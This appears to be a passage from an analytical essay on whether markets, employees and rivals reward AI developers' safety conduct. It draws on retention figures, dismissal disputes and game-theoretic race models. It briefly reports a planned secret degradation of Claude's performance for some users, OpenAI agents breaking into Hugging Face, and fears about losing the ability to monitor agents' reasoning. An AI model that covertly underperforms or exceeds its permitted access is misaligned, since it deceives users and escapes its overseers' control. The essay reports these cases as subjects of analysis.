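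Researchers could estimate how much buyers would pay for audited safety work by running an experiment with purchasing managers. Each manager would choose between offers for the same model that differed only in price and in whether outsiders had audited the developer's safety work. If managers split evenly between an audited offer at $11 and an unaudited one at $10, the typical manager would value the audit at about $1. That figure would probably be too high, because the managers wouldn't be spending real money. A trial with real contracts would be more convincing. The audit would also have to cover catastrophic risk separately from reliability.

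### Data retention for Claude Fable 5

One episode in 2026 comes closer to such a test, because it involved a specific safety measure that buyers could notice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it said it would keep all prompts and responses for 30 days to help spot new kinds of cyberattack. It would keep them for up to two years if its systems flagged a violation of its rules, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. The company said it would not train models on this data.

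Many business customers had come to expect zero retention, under which the developer stores nothing. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted in a report that the retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Microsoft restricted Fable 5 internally while continuing to use other Claude models under zero-retention terms. This is better evidence than the revenue totals because the same buyer was choosing among the same developer's products, and only one came with the rule. The models differed in other ways, but The Decoder attributes Microsoft's decision to the rule.

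OpenAI announced on 19 August that it could identify misuse without retaining customers' data. The next day, CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* reported that Anthropic had been working for months with more than 100 customers on a change to its own retention policy. Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September and began rolling out an early version on 23 November.

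The new system is only a partial reversal. Business customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can store them on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic receives an alert but cannot read the transcripts. When the change was announced, the June rule still applied to people using these models outside a business account, according to Pragya's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*.

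The episode fits the argument that buyers will not pay much to protect other people. The rule mainly protected potential victims of cyberattacks, while customers lost privacy. It also required customers to trust Anthropic to guard a month of confidential work, and many evidently preferred an arrangement that required less trust, despite the company's good reputation.

A more favourable interpretation is that the pushback led Anthropic to design a system that gives customers privacy without giving up monitoring. If the new scans work as well as the old ones, very little safety was lost. The hard case is when the attacker is the customer or one of its employees, because the details of the alert then go to the party under suspicion, and Anthropic has to judge from the alert alone how serious the matter is.

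### Hidden limits and visible faults

In June, researchers protested strongly against Anthropic's restriction on using Fable 5 for AI development. Anthropic had planned to secretly degrade the model's performance for users who were trying to train competing models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile." Anthropic told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff," apologised, and promised that users would be able to see any such measures in future (The Decoder). The Decoder's headline describes the throttling as already under way, but its article describes a plan, so it is unclear how many people the hidden limits affected.

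The documented facts are therefore a policy of secretly degrading Claude's performance on one kind of work, an apology, and a promise to make limits visible. They do not establish that Claude covertly sabotages users, for example by planting errors in their code or underperforming on other tasks. That would be a much more serious breach, and proving it would take direct evidence, such as repeated comparisons in which Claude did worse on AI-development work than on equally hard tasks of other kinds, without users being told of a limit. Even those results could have an innocent explanation, since models make mistakes and perform unevenly.

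But the June policy makes any such accusation harder to dismiss. A user who gets a poor answer usually cannot tell whether the model failed or the developer held it back. Secrecy therefore made part of Claude's reliability closer to a credence good, one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. A customer is annoyed when the model visibly refuses, but at least knows to go elsewhere.

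Whatever Anthropic's motive, the restriction was also a weak signal of concern for safety, because a purely commercial company could have adopted the same rule. Slowing down a competitor's research may reduce risk, but it also protects Anthropic's sales. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect took the restriction as a claim that nobody else could be trusted to do AI research, and an apology for hiding the limits does not address that complaint.

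OpenAI's case was easier in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flattering. The update endangered users, among others, so withdrawing it both reduced a danger and answered customers' complaints. With the retention rule, Anthropic had to choose between its customers' wishes and the protection of people who were mostly not its customers. Quick corrections like OpenAI's are evidence that a developer listens to users, but they don't show how it would act when users are content and someone else is at risk.

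### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages to list its risk factors.

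Anthropic, which sells itself on safety, warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could harm the whole industry's reputation. The company said its public statements on safety and regulation could also hurt its business by bringing investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and adverse visa decisions for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. It expected that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan).

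The warnings about reputation in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) give no probability or estimate of the loss. The law requires companies to disclose material risks, and a company may be sued if a risk it left out materialises, so lawyers list risks generously. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The filing's cover states that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. A long list could mean that a company is unusually dangerous, unusually candid or unusually thorough in its legal drafting. An investor can reasonably conclude that Anthropic considered it plausible that its safety reputation could lose it business as well as win it.

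OpenAI submitted its draft IPO filing confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so outsiders cannot check whether it describes the commercial value of trust differently or how it presents its own Pentagon contract.

On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz finds the S-1 less firm. He reads it as committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators, but making any slowdown in development conditional on the rest of the industry slowing too.

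Since the founders control the votes, shareholders can't force them to break the promise. Anthropic's bills are a more serious constraint. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion from the share sale. Of its computing and other commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, which it could pay even if a long delay cut its revenue sharply. More than $800 billion would remain, and Anthropic could not pay that without new investors if its sales were falling.

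## How employees respond to a developer's safety record

Many of Anthropic's employees own shares in the company, so they too lose money if its sales fall. But they know things customers and investors cannot find out. For example, if a developer skips a safety test, the engineer who was supposed to run it knows straight away.

When staff speak up, outsiders are more likely to detect a lapse. If staff objections raised the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two, a developer's expected loss from breaking its word would be five times as large. Staff can also punish a lapse that never becomes public, by resigning or refusing to do the work.

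Researchers are also hard to replace, because relatively few people have the experience to train a frontier model. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the British firm Zeki Data tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies. A developer loses a customer's payments when the customer leaves, but when a researcher leaves for a competitor, it loses their work and the competitor gains their know-how.

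The companies that attract the most AI workers often lose that position. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between firms from 2010 to 2022 using about 535 million employment records. In the United States, 72.6% of the most central tenth of firms in the network for AI jobs stayed in that group the following year, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. The records end in 2022 and cover far more than frontier developers, so they are only indirect evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic today.

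### Workers who accept less pay for work they value

In 2004, the economist Scott Stern studied whether scientists accept lower pay to work for employers that let them do science, for example by publishing their results. He looked at postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once and found that, among the offers each person received, those with more scientific freedom tended to pay less. He compared offers made to the same person because employers that encourage science may also hire the best researchers, who earn more everywhere, so comparing salaries across companies would be misleading.

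If AI researchers value safety the way Stern's biologists valued freedom in their own work, a developer with a good safety record can hire them for less, and it would lose that advantage if they stopped believing in the record. If 1,000 researchers each accepted $100,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere, the developer would save $100 million a year. But accepting lower pay for freedom in one's own work is different from accepting it to protect other people.

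*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about their employer's mission. A worker's effort e is the probability that a project succeeds, and it costs the worker e²/2. Success gives the worker a bonus b and personal satisfaction θ, so the worker chooses e = b + θ. The employer gains π from success and chooses b to maximize (π − b)(b + θ). Unless the worker has a good offer elsewhere, the bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does.

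Let π = 0.6. A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and makes an effort of 0.3. The employer's expected gain, before any fixed wage, is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A worker with θ = 0.2 gets a smaller bonus of 0.2 but makes an effort of 0.4, and the employer gains 0.16. If the employer then abandons the mission and θ falls to zero, effort halves to 0.2 and the gain drops to 0.08. Raising the bonus to 0.3 would raise the gain only to 0.09.

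Strong competition for workers makes abandoning the mission even more expensive. Suppose better offers elsewhere mean that b + θ has to reach 0.5 to keep the worker. The employer pays a motivated worker 0.3 and gains 0.15. Without the mission, it has to pay 0.5 and gains 0.05.

Besley and Ghatak also proved that when employers and workers can freely pair up, the only stable outcome is for workers to join employers who share their mission. Safety-minded researchers would then end up at developers that care about safety. But the proof assumes that everyone can see an employer's true mission, and applicants to a frontier developer cannot. Recruits who believed a false claim about safety will often find out on the job, so a developer's safety practices are closer to an experience good for staff than for customers.

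### Which developers keep their researchers

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) compared how many employees were still at each developer after two years. It used public LinkedIn profiles, which users write themselves and do not always update. It left out xAI because the company was too new, and counted Meta as a whole because Meta's AI staff have no separate company page. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire's next report (2026) gives no retention figures for individual developers, so the table shows the 2025 figures alongside Zeki's from August 2026, as Nolan reports them.

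| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in mid-2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 | not reported |
| xAI | excluded | not reported | not reported |

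SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. More recently, according to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Fast growth accounts for part of Anthropic's lead. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. If one grows by 27%, it has to hire 370 people, or 3.7 for each departure. If the other grows by 152%, it has to hire 1,620, or 16.2 for each departure. But Zeki's figures also imply that Anthropic loses about 7 of every 100 researchers it has at the start of the year, while OpenAI loses about 21. This is a rough estimate, because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years and the ratios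 cover only 2025.

Money is another possible explanation for why OpenAI lost more people than Anthropic, but rising share prices alone are a poor one. Some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they go public, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between the funding round early in 2026 and its November listing, so staff still due to receive shares had a strong reason to stay. But OpenAI's shares also became much more valuable, and the company sped up the vesting of new employees' stock and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, as *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports.

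Amodei refused to match the salaries Meta offered when trying to recruit researchers, according to TechRepublic. Anthropic's staff may have stayed for less money because they believed in its mission, as Stern's result would suggest, or because they expected their shares to be worth more than Meta's cash. Amodei seems unsure of recent recruits' motives. A source told Axios that he had expressed concern about people joining for the money rather than the mission.

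Researchers may also prefer a younger company for reasons unrelated to safety. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports that highly able graduates earn roughly 20% less at start-ups than their peers at established firms, and that they value autonomy and the chance to work on new technology. DeepMind has become less attractive in these respects. In 2025 it tightened its review of research papers and began holding some back for six months, and former staff complain that it now expects researchers to build products.

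In explaining the recent departures to Nolan, five current and former DeepMind employees mentioned cash offers, shares in rival companies, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Frustration at being behind is close to the opposite of a safety concern, since employees who leave over it are not asking the company to slow down.

A study like Stern's could separate these motives. Many researchers receive offers from several developers at once, so an economist could ask them what each offer was worth, how safe they thought each developer was, and which offer they took. If researchers regularly turned down more money to join the developer they considered safer, and the jobs were otherwise alike, that would be much better evidence than retention rates that safety affects where they choose to work.

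### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

The most powerful employee campaign at a frontier developer so far restored a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no details. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

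The threat to leave worked because nearly everyone made it and another employer had jobs waiting. Employees with that much leverage can overrule a board for any reason, but here they used it against directors whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its profits. The staff also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. The board never told them what Altman had done, so it would be unfair to say they chose money over safety. OpenAI later said an outside law firm had found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from safety concerns.

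In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, both had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. The next month the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

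In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. This gave the people who knew the most about the company the strongest financial reason to stay silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

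Altman apologised, saying he had not known about the threat to employees' shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. OpenAI dropped the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from them. It did not bring back the superalignment team, but it set up a Safety and Security Committee on its board. The committee at first included Altman and became independent of him that September.

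### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, with a post that drew more than 125 million views. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said both were racing to build AI that improves itself.

One employee left Anthropic with a warning after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. The timing is fairly good evidence that he believed the warning, because someone who did not would have had good reason to wait for the shares. He still holds shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised that company too.

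Coxon used stronger language than his evidence supports. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so later. His resignation is good evidence that an insider was seriously worried, but it does not establish that Anthropic had broken a promise.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). So at least one senior employee could publicly agree with a harsh critic. Later that month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators. It is hard to say how much Coxon's resignation influenced this, since Anthropic had been publicly expressing concern about the speed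 of AI for months.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company had invited METR to investigate how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. METR's staff and a contractor from another safety group, Redwood Research, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

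Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three told OpenAI's oversight bodies in a letter that they feared the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

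OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what the breach was.

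Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays a possible explanation from The Wall Street Journal. According to this account, OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model. The design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages.

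Much of each account could be true. The researchers may have shared something they considered necessary for safety work and OpenAI considered a trade secret. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the different reasons given to each person looked like pretexts, though he also discusses the later reporting on a leak. OpenAI has good reason to protect its designs, and disappearing messages would make it hard to check what the researchers had sent. But while the company keeps its evidence private, other employees cannot tell which conversations with outsiders could get them fired. Cautious employees will have fewer of these conversations, even if OpenAI is telling the truth. The Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence without publishing it and tell staff whether it supports the dismissals.

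### Does fear of losing staff change decisions?

Wiblin argues that public criticism works partly because AI companies fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and become harder to retain and hire. Some decisions fit his claim, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of its non-disparagement terms within days. But journalists, former employees and current staff were all pressing OpenAI to act, and it gave up little by doing so.

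In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed that decision but did not bind later managers, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Staff pressure does not always work at Google. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked the company to end its military contracts, and several of them told TIME months later that they had received no meaningful response.

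Wiblin's own recent example is mixed. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law that would let only the Commerce Secretary seek to halt dangerous training, and only through a single court. After heavy criticism online, the company promised to rewrite the part limiting states' powers. According to Wiblin, the promised changes still would not let a state halt training on its own. He was urging Anthropic's employees to object, so it is unclear how much of the pressure had come from them.

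At OpenAI, resignations did not save the superalignment team, and the company stood by its October dismissals despite the researchers' letter. The number of people involved seems to matter a great deal. Suppose 20 researchers would resign unless their employer delayed a model, and that replacing them would cost $10 million each, or $200 million in total. If the delay cost 10% of revenue for one month, a company with Anthropic's third-quarter sales would lose about $565 million, so it would accept the resignations. If 200 researchers made the same threat, replacing them would cost $2 billion, so the company would delay the model.

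Counting public disputes may understate the influence of staff, because managers who expect a revolt may never propose the plan that would cause it. The known cases support a narrower claim than Wiblin's: staff can win a specific concession that is fairly easy for the developer to make, or a difficult one if nearly all of them insist.

### When a company hires believers

A developer that recruits people who share its mission may end up with fewer people who question it. Besley and Ghatak observe that matching workers to missions makes an organisation more productive but also more conservative, because changing course becomes harder. This resistance to change helps preserve safety if managers want to abandon it, but does harm if the shared belief is mistaken, for example that the company has to stay at the frontier because someone worse would replace it.

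Someone who believes that will stay despite many objections to the company's conduct. Coxon said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. Anthropic's high retention could therefore mean that its staff approve of its conduct, or that they disapprove but think leaving would make things worse. Hubinger's reply is evidence that not everyone who believes in the mission stays silent. It is weaker evidence that employees discipline the company, because he agreed with Coxon and stayed. But believers have the most reason to react if they conclude that a company has betrayed its mission, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

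Sorting causes a different problem at the companies that safety-minded people leave, where managers then have less reason to fear resignations over safety. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern in which safety-focused researchers leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded staff stay or return. It argues that any safety insights the leavers produce elsewhere will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 researchers are willing to resign over a serious safety lapse. If 20 of them leave after a lapse and the developer replaces them with people who care mainly about pay, only 10 of the 100 would be willing to resign over the next one.

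## When trust lets rival developers cooperate

Whether caution is worthwhile for a developer depends partly on what its rivals do. Even if its whole staff would resign over a skipped safety test, it still has to decide how to respond when a competitor skips that test and releases first. If it waits, it may lose customers without removing the danger, since the competitor's model is already on sale.

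### Why rivals may all be less careful than they want to be

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed this problem while all three were working at OpenAI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developing AI carefully takes time and money that a company may never recover.
2. Customers, courts and regulators push AI companies to be careful, but less strongly than they push companies in older industries.
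3. Being first is valuable, so when one company cuts safety work to go faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs.
4. The companies would nevertheless prefer that all of them were careful.

If the premises are true, developers face a collective action problem. They would all be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means keeping safety work at an acceptable level on the understanding that others will do the same. Companies that cooperate this way can still compete to build the best product.

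The second premise explains why drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, have not abandoned safety. Regulation and liability make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seems to think market pressure is enough for AI. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued in September 2026 that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. That incentive applies to faults that customers notice, but not to hidden risks to other people.

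Askell and colleagues are less sure of the third premise. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is worth more than being first, developers have little reason to race.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mostly what the developers themselves have said. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for pacing, deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. But a developer risks little by saying it would slow down if everyone else did.

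### How much trust caution requires

Suppose two developers each choose to be cautious or to rush. The table shows what a developer gets, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Developer rushes | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability, in the developer's view, that its rival will be cautious. Caution is worth 4p on average, because it is worth 4 if the rival is cautious and 0 if the rival rushes. Rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Caution is at least as good if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

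This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. If each developer thinks the other is 60% likely to be cautious, both rush and get 2. Neither wanted to take advantage of the other, and each would have got 4 if both had been cautious.

Cooperation is harder with more rivals. Suppose a developer has four rivals that decide independently, and its payoff from caution is 0 if any of them rushes. The developer then needs to think each rival is about 90% likely to be cautious, since that makes the chance that all four are cautious about 2/3 (0.9⁴).

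Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. High trust means a higher p, for example because a rival has let outsiders confirm that it ran its safety tests. The other four change the payoffs:

| Factor | Meaning | Example | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual caution is worth more | Joint research solves a safety problem that both have | 4 becomes 5 | 1/2 |
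| Low exposure | Being cautious alone costs less | Some customers pay extra for the safer model | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains less | Courts make the company that rushed pay for harm | 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual rushing is worse | An accident brings costly rules for the whole industry | 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

With these payoffs, a one-point improvement in any of the four lowers the trust needed from 2/3 to 1/2. The developers who were 60% confident would then both be cautious, even though neither had become more confident in the other.

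Trust in this argument is only a prediction of what the rival will do, so a rival that is cautious because a regulator is watching can be trusted as much as one that is cautious on principle. When a developer visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has a reason to trust it more in return. Distrust is returned in the same way, so Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness, so that a mistake or misunderstanding doesn't set off a cycle of retaliation.

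### When trust is not enough

Now suppose a developer that rushes alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release wins most of the market. If its rival is cautious, a developer then gets 5 by rushing and 4 by being cautious. If its rival rushes, it gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a reputation for caution doesn't help in it, because rivals do better by rushing whether or not they expect caution in return.

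A penalty of 2 on the lone rusher brings its payoff down to 3. The game is then the same as the first one, and caution is again worthwhile if p is at least 2/3. The developers still need trust, but the penalty makes that trust useful. If outsiders catch only half of those who rush, the penalty has to be 4 to have the same average effect.

The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. If it applies to anyone who rushes, including two developers who rush together, mutual rushing is worth 0 and caution is at least as good as rushing, whatever the rival does. A law that applies to everyone can therefore work between companies that do not trust each other at all.

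Developers also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and each is cautious until it discovers that the other has rushed, and always rushes after that. With the payoff of 5 restored and no penalty, rushing gains 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year. If d is again the discount factor, caution is at least as good as rushing when 1 ≤ 2d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/3, and most companies have a discount factor above 1/3.

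But this assumes that each developer finds out within a year if the other is rushing. If a company could rush in secret for n years, caution would be the better choice only if dⁿ were at least 1/3. At d = 0.9, that holds for delays of up to ten years. At d = 0.6, which might describe a company that thinks the race will soon be over, it holds for two years but not three. Ways of verifying conduct are therefore most useful to companies that expect the race to end soon.

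More trust can even make matters worse. Suppose two developers that both rush are likely to cause a disaster, so each gets −10. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the cautious one gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival is cautious, rushing is worth 5p − 10(1 − p), or 15p − 10, and caution is worth 4p. Rushing is worth more once p is above about 0.91, so a developer that is nearly sure of its rival's caution will rush. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about trust do not hold in games of this kind.

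### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success.

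Suppose n teams don't know any team's skill, including their own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains x × es/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses x/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(ne). If μ/(ne) is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

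With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both 1/2. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams minded losing half as much (e = 1/2), they would choose full safety. They would also choose full safety if skill varied twice as much (μ = 2), because cutting corners would then have less effect on who wins.

In *Racing to the precipice*, knowing more about rivals' skill also increases the danger. If the two teams in the first example can see each other's skill, the one behind has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions. The leader then sets its safety level equal to its lead in skill, the most it can have and still win. The average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

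Trust matters in this model because it lowers enmity between teams. A team that believes its rival would use powerful AI well loses less if the rival wins, so it takes fewer risks to prevent that. Teams don't need to trust each other to keep promises, because the model doesn't include any. If Murgia is right that each company thinks its rival too flawed to be entrusted with powerful AI, enmity is high among today's developers.

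Askell and colleagues want developers to be more open, mainly about their conduct, such as which safety rules they follow. The result on information from Armstrong and colleagues concerns openness about skill, so it conflicts with that advice less than it seems to. But it is hard to provide one kind of openness without the other. A developer that publishes the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities shows that it ran them, and also shows rivals how capable its model is.

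*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers over the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys all three businesses. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

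| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back alone | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | not reported | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend 50%. The top row is therefore an assumption, and the gap between the rows depends on it. If racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

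Racing developers go so fast because they need a much larger reduction in risk before they will accept a delay. Under a common rule, another month is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by 0.0025. A racing developer counts only the third of the hazard that affects its own business, which raises the threshold to 0.0075. Its fear of losing the prize adds another 0.075. It therefore waits only if a month of delay reduces the hazard by about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

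A voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold in this model, because each developer would gain by speeding up even if it were certain that the others would keep their word. Trust doesn't help here, just as it doesn't in the two-developer game where the lone rusher gets 5. One reason is that each developer in Gan's model chooses one speed for the whole period, so none can respond when another speeds up. Real developers can respond if they find out in time.

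Gan also finds that if all three published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so they would have nothing to gain by hurrying. This differs from the result in *Racing to the Precipice* because publishing a finding gives rivals the capability itself, while the teams in the older model learn only who is ahead. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing would also inform foreign rivals.

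### The obstacle of competition law

Two developers that trust each other completely could still break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

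According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, a pacing agreement could count as a limit on output. If a court took that view, the companies probably could not defend the agreement on safety grounds. The guide adds that an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company still setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compared four versions of a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities:

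| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails a test | Considerable, because they are agreeing to limit output |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Still present, but an independent auditor and objective tests help to argue for the rule of reason |
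| A law requires the pause | None |

More binding agreements need less trust but carry more legal risk. If two developers agreed not to undercut each other, a court could treat it as ordinary price fixing, even if they did it so that both could afford safety research.

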